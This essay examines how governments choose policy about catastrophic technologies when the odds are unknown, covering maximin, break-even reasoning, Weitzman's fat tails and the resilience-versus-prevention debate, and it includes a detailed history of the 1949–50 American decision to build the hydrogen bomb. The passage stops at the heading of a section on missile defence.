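# Worst-case planning and resilience in national security decisions about dangerous technologies

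## How a government can weigh a catastrophe it cannot put odds on

Worst-case planning means choosing policy by the most damaging outcome that officials think possible, with little or no weight on how likely it is. In national security it has shaped decisions about nuclear weapons, missile defence, terrorism, pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. It usually leads a government to attempt prevention, by forbidding a technology, giving it up, or trying to keep others from getting it. The main alternative is to expect that prevention will sometimes fail and to spend money on resilience and response. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand a shock, keep essential functions going, recover and adapt. Response is what the authorities do once an incident has begun, from detection and containment to treatment, repair and emergency powers.

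Each course has drawbacks that the government has to accept to guard against a catastrophe that may never happen. Stockpiles and spare hospital beds may sit idle for decades. A ban gives up whatever good the technology would have done, and a state that slows down while its rivals carry on may lose military, economic or diplomatic position.

Economists usually compare such choices by expected harm. They multiply the damage of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 2% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected harm of $20 million, so a measure that removes the whole danger is worth taking if it costs less than that. Analysts can estimate the probabilities of floods and car crashes from decades of records. No such records exist for a weapon that no state has built or a pathogen that no laboratory has made, so analysts lack the probabilities they need to calculate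 expected harm.

### Missing probabilities

The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, traces the problem to 1921. That year the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each distinguished risk, where people can attach probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can name the outcomes but have no basis for the odds. Keynes counted roulette as risk, and the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention as uncertainty. Of the uncertain cases he wrote, "We simply do not know." Sunstein also cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who imagined asking a political scientist how likely Norway is to be a democracy in the year 3000 and getting a figure that nobody would act on.

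According to Sunstein, people cannot assign probabilities to an event when it is new, when the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can foresee, or when the causes are too many to trace. A new weapon that several rival states might build meets all three conditions. Policy analysts often use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes.

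Official procedures tend to assume that analysts can estimate the probability of harm. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that cost-benefit analysis has been central to American rule making since 1981, and that every significant regulation needs approval from a White House office that reviews the analysis. The method works when analysts can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, points out that they often cannot do so for catastrophes, which may be unprecedented, such as runaway AI and climate tipping points, or extremely rare, such as a global pandemic from a novel virus. Leaving such a catastrophe out of the analysis can badly skew the result.

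Some economists deny that there are events to which people cannot assign odds. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every event, because an observer can infer such numbers from their choices. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and that this doesn't show the dogs never face real uncertainty. He concedes that a complete absence of odds is rare. Officials can often say that the probability of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, but not where in that range it lies. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and knowing the range is enough for many decisions.

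Officials can also wait and learn. The White House guidance on cost-benefit analysis that was in force until 2023 allowed agencies to put off a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has its own downsides. Sunstein points out that the ignorance that makes waiting attractive also prevents anyone from working out what they would lose by waiting.

### The break-even formula

A government that cannot say how likely a catastrophe is can still ask how likely it would have to be. A measure pays if

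p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, s the share of that loss that the measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure. Dividing C by L × s gives the break-even probability, the point at which the measure just earns its cost.

Suppose a vaccine stockpile costs $2 billion and the epidemic it guards against would do $400 billion of damage. If the vaccine would avert half of the damage, the stockpile is worth buying when the probability of the epidemic is above 1%. If it would avert only a twentieth, the threshold rises to 10%. Officials who disagree about whether the probability is 3% or 8% can still agree to buy the more effective vaccine and not the weaker one.

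The share averted deserves as much scrutiny as the probability but often gets less. Prevention reduces the danger by making the catastrophe less likely, and preparation by making it less damaging, but the share either one averts can be small. A state that bans a technology at home while its rivals keep developing it may avert very little of the danger, and a response plan that depends on two weeks' warning averts nothing if the warning never arrives. The cost term, C, needs the same care, and for a ban it should include the strategic disadvantages of delay.

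Sunstein shows that break-even reasoning can settle some decisions even when analysts know only a range of outcomes. In one example, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and will bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Analysts cannot say how likely any value in that range is, but the regulation should go ahead because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same logic, a regulator should not ban a technology that does $500 million of harm and brings at least $600 million of benefit. In an earlier article, Sunstein (2015) granted that break-even reasoning falls short of full cost-benefit analysis, since officials use it when important variables are missing, but he defended it as a real test of whether a measure improves welfare.

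The test fails when the ranges are too wide. Sunstein's example is a technology whose costs might be anything from zero to $900 billion, or human extinction, and whose benefits might be just as large. Some theorists would then treat every outcome as equally likely. He calls that arbitrary, because lacking a reason to prefer one set of odds doesn't justify assuming equal odds.

### Rules that need no probabilities

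Under maximin, a government picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely any outcome is. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, illustrates the rule's appeal with two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who knows nothing about the odds is wise to take the second. If that person learns that the bullet comes once in ten million tries and the slap almost every time, the first looks better.

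Gardiner took his defence of the rule from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that maximin made sense only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above the safe minimum, and the other options include outcomes that one can hardly accept. Gardiner argued that precaution against the worst case is right when all three conditions hold and the threat is credible. Judging whether a threat is credible still requires some view of how likely it is. British planners use a comparable filter when they prepare for a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of a risk after they have excluded highly unlikely variants.

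In national security, the condition about gains is the hard one to meet. Governments fight over dangerous technologies because they expect great benefits from them or fear what an adversary would do with them. A minister who cared little about either would not find the decision difficult. Sunstein makes a parallel point about regulation. A society should pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, but a rule that covers only such cases is trivial, since real precautions are expensive.

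He also describes what happens to a society that applies maximin to everything. It faces ten, twenty or a thousand hazards with catastrophic worst cases and unknown odds, and just as many that would be very bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. It spends so much on preventing the first few catastrophes that it has nothing left for the harms that are almost certain. Defence budgets are prone to this problem because an imaginative planner can always think of another catastrophe.

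Economists since the 1970s have objected that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this objection supposes the chooser has probabilities and ignores them, whereas the case for maximin applies when there are none. He advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the government gives up by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions without any odds. If a ban would forgo a possible $2 billion a year to avoid a possible loss of $10 million, the worst case is not bad enough to justify the ban. In his 2020 article *Maximin*, Sunstein concludes that the rule is in general likely to reduce well-being and becomes attractive only under certain conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same thing.

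Minimax regret is a rule for people who worry about having chosen wrongly. For each possible state of the world, the analyst finds the option that would have turned out best and measures how much worse each other option does, which is that option's regret. The government then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a ban causes a loss of 100 whether or not the danger is real, while a permit causes a loss of 101 if the danger is real and none if it is not. Under maximin, the government chooses the ban because its worst loss is 100 rather than 101. Under minimax regret, it chooses the permit because the permit's largest regret is 1, while the ban's is 100. A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option, even one that nobody ends up choosing, can reverse the ranking of the existing options.

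Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposed a milder principle, that governments are right to guard against the worst case where a catastrophe could happen. His reasons were partly psychological and political. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits go to someone else much later. His other reason was the difference between risk and uncertainty. In a companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) added that when the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm are unknown, regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A government buys such an option when it funds a detection network or drafts a law it can pass in a week. The principle favours caution but does not set how much, so a government needs another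 way to decide the amount.

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for deep uncertainty. It is more a procedure than a rule. The analysts run a proposed policy through a computer model under many combinations of assumptions. They search the results for the conditions in which the policy fails, alter the policy to cover those conditions, and run it again. The plan they recommend does acceptably well across most of the combinations, though it may not be the best plan in any of them. They consider probabilities late in the process, if at all. A minister might learn, for example, that a plan fails when warning time drops below two weeks, and can then judge whether to worry about that. Capability-based planning, in which a government builds abilities useful in many different emergencies, rests on similar reasoning. Neither approach protects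 against conditions that nobody thought to include, and someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

### Weitzman's fat tails

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that for some dangers the extreme cases, however unlikely, can outweigh everything else in the calculation. He considered missing probabilities a more serious problem than the approaches above do, which treat them as a gap in the evidence that a sensible rule can work around.

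The argument depends on the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers rare and extreme events. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, the probability of an event falls at least exponentially as the event gets more extreme, so an analyst can ignore everything past a certain point with almost no effect on the result. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly. Weitzman claimed that fat tails come from ignorance itself. Suppose that the growth of a society's consumption follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Analysts must estimate the width from a finite number of past observations, so they can never quite rule out that the true curve is wider than the data suggest. When they average over all the widths that remain possible, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but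 has fat tails.

He then multiplied those probabilities by the value of what is at stake. Economists commonly assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. On one standard setting, halving consumption makes the extra unit four times as valuable, and the value climbs without limit as consumption approaches zero. As the scale of a disaster grows, its probability shrinks as a power of that scale, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value, which cost-benefit analysis needs, is infinite.

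Weitzman kept the answer finite by putting a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to a number resembling the value of a statistical life, the sum that people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death. Here the number represents the value of civilisation's survival. His "dismal theorem" states that expected value grows without bound as this number grows, for any finite amount of data. The answer therefore depends on a figure that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. One of his illustrations sets the figure at 1,000 times annual consumption per head and supposes a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. On those assumptions, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe. With 100 in place of 1,000, the same equations give about a third.

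He concluded that dangers with no known upper limit call for a "generalized precautionary principle", and he put the burden of proof on any analyst who wanted to exclude the most extreme outcomes. But he asked whether the principle would freeze all progress if governments took it literally, and he admitted that he did not know how much extra caution it called for. He thought each danger needed its own assessment. Large asteroids worried him less than climate change, because astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to establish that the odds are very low. His other candidates included pandemics, biotechnology, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems".

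The main reply came from William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built some of the first models of the costs of climate change. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) accepted the mathematics but disputed the assumptions. He showed that the expected loss becomes infinite only if the tail is very fat or the aversion to near-zero consumption is very strong, and gave one numerical example where this happens and one where it does not. He also found such strong aversion unrealistic, because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of arriving were one in a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros. Using two databases of historical collapses in consumption, he found that their tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

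Another of Nordhaus's objections matters more for choosing between policies. The theorem concerns the size of the expected loss, but a government needs to know how much each option would change that loss. If an asteroid strike could be unboundedly bad but no available measure would prevent the worst strikes, those strikes should not affect which measure the government chooses. Nordhaus offered a practical test that also applies to other dangers. A city sets its building code for the worst earthquake in a hundred years and keeps houses 100 metres from the fault. It then repeats the analysis for the worst earthquake in a thousand years, and in ten thousand. If the distance hardly changes, the city can ignore the more extreme earthquakes. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy.

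In a symposium that also included an article by Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to their particular form. Together, the two economists' arguments give planners a usable position. A worst case without a ceiling is a good reason to distrust any analysis that stops at the likely outcomes, but planners cannot choose a policy on that basis until someone has checked how each policy changes the tail and whether it has a tail of its own. Weitzman had already raised the second issue when he asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of nuclear power and geoengineering, two of the proposed remedies.

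### Anticipation and resilience

Decision theory leaves open what kind of measure a government should take. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, usually under central control. Resilience means coping with dangers after they have appeared and learning from them how to recover in better shape. A regulator who forbids the sale of a risky drug practises anticipation. A pharmaceutical industry able to produce new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience for its country.

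Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually the better strategy. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, he reasoned that many serious risks, perhaps most, come as surprises. (The institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against regulation, quotes him as an ally.) Money spent on preventing a foreseen danger does nothing against an unforeseen one, whereas wealth, spare capacity and technical skill help against nearly any danger. Prevention also consumes resources that later generations could have used against dangers of their own.

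Anticipation works best where officials can foresee the danger and know how to stop it, as with locks on nuclear warheads. Resilience works better where there are many possible dangers and nobody knows which will occur or how to prevent it. Unfamiliar technologies often fall between the two, since experts can describe the catastrophe in outline but cannot say what would set it off.

Wildavsky's case for resilience is seriously limited for weapons and pathogens, because learning from an error requires that someone survive it with the means to learn. A society can recover from a chemical spill or a crippled power grid, but it may not be able to recover from a large nuclear exchange. Weitzman's unbounded losses and Sunstein's irreversible harms count most heavily in such cases. A defender of resilience therefore has to show that response measures would work against the particular disaster. Sunstein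 counts building resilience as one form of precaution, which suggests that governments will often want both prevention and resilience and that the argument is about how much of each.

### An invented danger and three options

An example with made-up losses shows how the rules can recommend different choices. A government learns of a technology that might be able to cause a disaster. If the danger is real and the government does nothing, the loss is 1,000. Preparing would cost 10 and avert 70% of the damage, while restricting the technology would cost 60 and avert 90%.

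| Option | Loss if the danger is real | Loss if it is not | Expected harm at probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000p |
| Prepare | 310 | 10 | 10 + 300p |
| Restrict | 160 | 60 | 60 + 100p |

A government that minimises expected harm does nothing when the probability is below about 1.4%, prepares when it is between that and 25%, and restricts when it is higher. The break-even formula gives the same thresholds. Preparing is worthwhile when p × 1,000 × 0.7 exceeds 10. Restricting costs 50 more than preparing and averts a further 20% of the damage, so it is worth the extra expense when p × 1,000 × 0.2 exceeds 50. Officials who are confident only that the probability lies between 2% and 20% therefore know enough to choose preparation.

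Maximin ignores probability and picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Restricting has a worst-case loss of 160, compared with 1,000 and 310 for the other two options, so the government would restrict even if the odds of catastrophe were one in a billion. Minimax regret leads to the same choice here, because restricting also has the smallest maximum regret, at 60 compared with 840 and 150.

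So far, the most restriction can lose is 160. This makes restriction look better than it is, because the table leaves out rivals. In a third possible state of the world, the disaster never comes, but a competitor uses the delay to pull ahead, and the government that held back loses 500. A government that did nothing loses nothing in that case, and one that prepared loses the 10 it spent.

| Option | Danger real | No danger | Rival exploits the delay | Worst loss |
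|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Prepare | 310 | 10 | 10 | 310 |
| Restrict | 160 | 60 | 500 | 500 |

A government that follows either maximin or minimax regret now prepares. Comparing expected harm also shifts the choice toward preparing, but gradually. Each percentage point of probability that the rival succeeds raises the threshold for restriction by 2.2 points, so with a 10% chance of losing ground to the rival, the danger must be more than 47% likely before restricting beats preparing.

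Preparation looks good in this table because it averts most of the damage. Suppose it averted only 5%, as might happen with a fast-spreading pathogen and no vaccine. The loss with preparation, if the danger is real, would then be 960. The worst losses would become 1,000, 960 and 500, and the government would go back to restricting. Preparation has a better worst case than restriction only if it averts more than 51% of the damage. An analyst using robust decision making would look for a threshold like this, and officials could use exercises and field trials to test whether preparation would meet it, without settling the odds of the disaster.

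The government in the example feared disaster equally each time. It reversed itself twice because someone added a bad outcome to the list and someone else lowered an estimate of how well preparation works. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, had already argued that governments should reject the strong form of the precautionary principle because it "leads in no directions at all". If every course of action carries some risk, a principle that forbids risky courses forbids them all, including inaction. Worst-case reasoning can identify a policy when only one option could lead to catastrophe. When restraint has a worst case too, two advisers can both plan for the worst and recommend opposite policies, because one is thinking of the disaster and the other of the rival.

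## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September. For the next four months, a small group of American officials and scientists argued, mostly in secret, about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Some thought the worst outcome would be for such a weapon to exist at all, while others thought it would be for only the Soviet Union to have one.

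The physicist Herbert York (1975) writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, Americans already thought the Cold War was going badly and getting worse. Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union had blockaded West Berlin, and Mao Zedong's army had taken Peking. Many Americans had counted on their atomic monopoly to make up for the larger armies on the communist side. In 1945, most atomic scientists had estimated that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, and its first test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. But many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and they reacted as if the test were a great surprise.

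An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. In a hydrogen bomb, which people at the time called the "Super", the heat of a fission bomb makes nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release far more energy. Deuterium is cheap, and once designers know how to ignite it, they can enlarge the explosion by adding more, limited only by what a plane or ship can carry.

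Officials expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an existing atomic bomb. The area destroyed grows more slowly, roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy, because a blast spreads in three dimensions and a city covers two. A hundredfold increase in energy therefore destroys about 20 times the area, and a thousandfold increase about 100 times. Estimates of the area the Super would destroy ranged from 150 to 1,000 square miles, compared with about 120 square miles for the whole of Moscow.

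### The scientists' advice

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists whether to begin an all-out effort to build the Super. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Eight of its nine members attended, and none endorsed the proposal (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

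In 1949 the General Advisory Committee gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It warned that only a full explosion would show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties because he objected to the weapon on moral grounds. York rejects the charge because, given what was known in 1949, the forecast could hardly have been more favourable. The forecast was also about right, since the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb three years later.

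Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority annex recommending that the United States never produce the hydrogen bomb. They argued that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that the radioactivity from a few very large bombs might have global effects. Because its power had no inherent limit, they wrote, it "might become a weapon of genocide". They doubted that the Soviet Union would build one within a decade. If it built and used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They hoped American restraint would set an example and put some limits on total war.

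Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, who wrote the minority annex, condemned the weapon even more strongly, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors, and that American atomic bombs would be adequate for retaliation. Fermi and Rabi did not say what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused. The Atomic Energy Commission took them to mean that American restraint should depend on a Soviet pledge when it passed on their advice.

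The committee opposed building the Super but recommended a larger effort on other nuclear weapons. It called for studies of how to produce more uranium and plutonium, and for more intensive work on battlefield atomic weapons. It also backed the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel. Scientists would therefore have kept learning about fusion even though the government was not building the Super. This programme was the committee's hedge against being wrong about Soviet intentions. It relied on deterring an attack, and the committee did not propose ways for a city to recover from one.

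### The fear of a Soviet monopoly

The five atomic energy commissioners were also divided. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent their views to Truman on 9 November with a covering letter, *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman* (1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government in secret about international control, and to build the weapon if the approach failed. Dean argued that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of Western European allies.

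All five commissioners agreed on the technical premises, several of which bear on the danger of waiting. They thought that the United States would need at least three years to develop the bomb and that the Soviet Union could probably do it in a comparable time. They believed that the United States would be able to detect the first Soviet test. They also reported that, by 1956, Supers might not enable the country to destroy a much larger area in retaliation than fission bombs made from the same material.

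The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) dealt with the same question more briefly. On 23 November they told the secretary of defence that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They added that an American decision not to build it would not stop others from doing so, and that military considerations "decisively outweigh" any moral objections. They did not explain what the Soviet Union could do, if it alone had hydrogen bombs, that American atomic bombs would not deter.

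Two days later Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, urged a programme at the highest priority and no longer mentioned approaching the Soviet government first. He thought the weapon might take only about two years to perfect, so a Soviet project that had started some years earlier might be almost finished. He wrote that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. Strauss also corrected one of the opponents' worst-case estimates. The commission had told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but new studies put the number at many hundreds.

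Senator Brien McMahon made the fullest case for building the bomb in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*. He accused the scientists of contradicting themselves. He argued that if the Super could do no more than existing weapons, there was no reason to single it out, and that if it was a new order of destruction, it must be decisive in war. He calculated that the United States would need 143 fission bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles.

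The scientists could answer that a weapon may be far more destructive without being much more useful. By McMahon's own figures, about 18 fission bombs would cover an area the size of Moscow, and he conceded that opponents of the Super counted only two or three Soviet cities large enough to require it. He replied by listing other possible targets, including oil fields, fleets and troops in the field.

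He had a better argument about the American deterrent. An attacker with half a dozen Supers could use them on the largest industrial areas, which would free hundreds of fission bombs to use against air and sea bases. The victim might then have too few planes left to retaliate. If so, a large stockpile of atomic bombs would not guarantee safety, because its value depended on how much would survive a surprise attack.

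McMahon did not estimate how likely such an attack was. He wrote that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain", whereas an American lead would at least leave a chance of survival. He passed on a scientist's advice to picture Soviet planes and submarines carrying Supers toward American cities, and to "move heaven and earth" to get the weapon first. He also told Truman that civil defence measures such as a disaster corps and dispersed hospitals would be futile against the Super. The programme seemed cheap compared with such a disaster. He estimated that it would cost $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime atomic bomb project.

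According to York, other advocates, including the physicist Edward Teller, argued that forgoing the bomb would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. The claim that a rival would build the weapon anyway was central to their case, and it has returned in the 2026 dispute over frontier AI. But this claim supports building the weapon only if a rival's monopoly on it would do serious harm. The scientists who opposed the bomb admitted that the Soviet Union might build it regardless, but argued that this would make little difference while the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs.

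### Truman's order

The commissioners also disagreed about how easily a president could reverse a decision not to build the bomb. Smyth preferred to say no because a refusal would be easier to reverse than a full-speed programme. This was an early version of Sunstein's argument for keeping options open. Strauss objected that if the United States renounced the weapon and then took it up again during a crisis, the Soviet government might read the change as a sign of hostile intent. He also doubted that Soviet leaders would believe the renunciation.

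Truman referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence. The scientific advisers reviewed their position in early December, and none wished to change it. On 31 January 1950 Truman acted on the committee's report. In a letter to Lilienthal, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*, he directed the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Department of Defense. The same day Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, told the public that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the "so-called hydrogen or superbomb", until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

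Truman's order to determine whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible in effect required building one, because the scientists had already explained that the only way to find out whether it worked was to make one and explode it. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) shows that his advisers had asked whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge more fundamental decisions. Truman responded by ordering a review of American objectives and strategy in light of Soviet nuclear capabilities. He ordered it on 31 January, the same day as the feasibility programme, so the review began too late to inform that order.

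Nobody tried the diplomatic approach that Dean and Strauss had first suggested. McGeorge Bundy, who later served Presidents Kennedy and Johnson as national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. He believed that the two countries may have missed a great opportunity for arms control, and he noted that habitual secrecy kept the debate to a few participants. He returned to Rabi's idea in his book *Danger and Survival*. According to a reviewer in the same magazine, Rabi wanted something like a ban on thermonuclear tests and would have developed the weapon only if that effort failed. Both sides of the debate disregarded his suggestion, Oppenheimer and Conant because they wanted no hydrogen bomb at all, and Teller and Strauss because they wanted one.

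Such a ban would have suited this weapon unusually well. It would not have depended on trust if no country could be confident of a design without exploding it and others would probably detect the explosion. McMahon doubted that distant instruments could identify a fusion explosion, though he granted that the blast from a full-sized Super would be hard to miss. He also asked what good it would do to learn of a Soviet test if the United States was already too far behind to catch up.

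### York's alternative worlds

York tried to answer that question in his 1975 article and developed the argument in his book *The Advisors* (1976). He began with the actual test dates. The United States exploded "Mike", the first true superbomb, on 1 November 1952, with the energy of 10 million tons of TNT, and tested "King", a fission bomb of 500,000 tons, the same month. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a device that burned some fusion fuel, which Americans called "Joe 4". Its yield was probably below King's, and its designers could not scale it up as they could a superbomb. The first Soviet superbomb followed in November 1955, 20 months after "Bravo", a 15-million-ton American superbomb that engineers could readily adapt for delivery by aircraft.

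Some accounts had treated Joe 4 as a true hydrogen bomb and concluded that the Soviet Union was only ten months behind. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) compared the first tests of corresponding designs and put the gap at three years.

York then supposed that Truman had accepted the scientists' advice. He assumed that the United States would have improved its fission bombs, as they recommended, and that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. Joe 4 would still have exploded in August 1953. American scientists would have known at once that it was partly thermonuclear, and the government would have responded with a crash programme of its own.

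If that programme had repeated the schedule that followed Truman's real decision, the first American superbomb test would have come in April 1956. York thought the programme would probably have moved faster, because scientists would have had three more years of theoretical work, the results of a 1951 booster test, fully working fast electronic computers, and broader political support than in 1950. He therefore put the test between September 1955 and April 1956.

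He considered two possible dates for the Soviet test. In his "worst plausible alternative world", the Soviet Union keeps to its real schedule and tests in November 1955. In his "most probable alternative world", it doesn't test until 1957 or 1958, because it never learns from Mike that a much better design exists and has no fallout from Mike to analyse.

| First tests | Actual dates | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
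|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet device with some fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | Three years | About one to three years | Between two months ahead and five months behind |

York thought five months would have mattered little, because a country typically needs several years to go from a successful prototype to a large number of deployed weapons. Production capacity would have mattered more, and the United States was ahead in that. By 1955 it had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had about 200. The United States would also have had King for the few targets that called for so large a bomb. York concluded that the common belief that restraint would have led to disaster was "almost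 surely wrong".

York also thought that without the American programme, both sides might have discovered the superbomb only after Eisenhower and Khrushchev had taken power. Those leaders were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. York put the odds of their agreeing to stop the superbomb well below even, but thought a chance of agreement was worth a small risk.

### Sakharov's objection

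The physicist Andrei Sakharov thought American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*, he made the key contribution to the Soviet superbomb of 1955. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do, and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He believed they would have taken an American renunciation as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity.

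Evidence from Soviet sources supports him on how early the interest began. In November 1945 Beria sent a physicist to Copenhagen with questions for Niels Bohr, including one about a superbomb. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* recounts that by June 1948 the physicist Igor Tamm had orders to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and that he brought Sakharov into the work. At about the time of Truman's decision, the Soviet government ordered a high-priority programme and set a target of 1954 for the device that became Joe 4.

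Sakharov's testimony that Stalin would not have stopped weakens the majority's hope of leading by example and Bundy's argument that an opportunity was missed, at least while Stalin lived. It weakens York's main argument much less, because both of his alternative worlds already assume that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead.

Other parts of York's estimates are also open to challenge. Soviet scientists later claimed they had botched their analysis of Mike's fallout. If so, Mike helped them less than York supposed, though it still showed them that a very large explosion was possible. His most probable world would then look more like his worst plausible one. On the American side, nobody in January 1950 knew how to make a superbomb. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the workable design in 1951, while preparing a test in the programme Truman had started. They might not have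 found it as quickly in a programme that began in 1953. If the American test had slipped two years beyond York's latest date, the Soviet Union would have led by almost two and a half years, and the United States would have had to depend on its fission bombs for much longer.

### Pricing the delay

York had information that Truman lacked. Strauss feared that a Soviet Super might be nearly ready. He was wrong, but his fear was reasonable two months after the first Soviet atomic bomb had surprised officials. An assessment of the decision should consider how much harm a delay would have done if he had been right.

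Suppose the Soviet Union had tested a superbomb in November 1951, two years after his letter. Even with Truman's go-ahead in January 1950, the United States would have been a year behind, since it tested Mike in November 1952. If it had waited for the Soviet test and then taken the same 33 months that separated Truman's decision from Mike, it would have been 33 months behind. Waiting would therefore have lengthened the Soviet lead by 21 months. Opponents of delay often blame delay for the rival's whole lead, including the part that starting at once would not prevent.

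The danger of delay also depends on what the rival could do with those months. The Joint Chiefs did not consider this when they declared a Soviet monopoly intolerable. The Soviet Union would have needed time to turn a test device into a force of deliverable bombs, and throughout that time it would have faced American atomic bombs that could already destroy its largest cities. The existing deterrent therefore made delay much less dangerous, as long as enough bombers would survive a first strike. McMahon's scenario was thus a reason to protect the bombers, as well as or instead of building a larger bomb.

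Going ahead also had strategic drawbacks. The commissioners had warned Truman that the United States might be more vulnerable than the Soviet Union to a bomb delivered by ship, and that two Super programmes would intensify the arms race. If York was right about what Soviet scientists learned from Mike, the American programme also brought forward the Soviet weapon that its supporters most feared. In the preface to *The Advisors*, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), he wrote that American policies had made the technological arms race advance substantially faster than the country's own security required.

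## Missile threat estimates and missile defence, from the 1950s to Golden Dome

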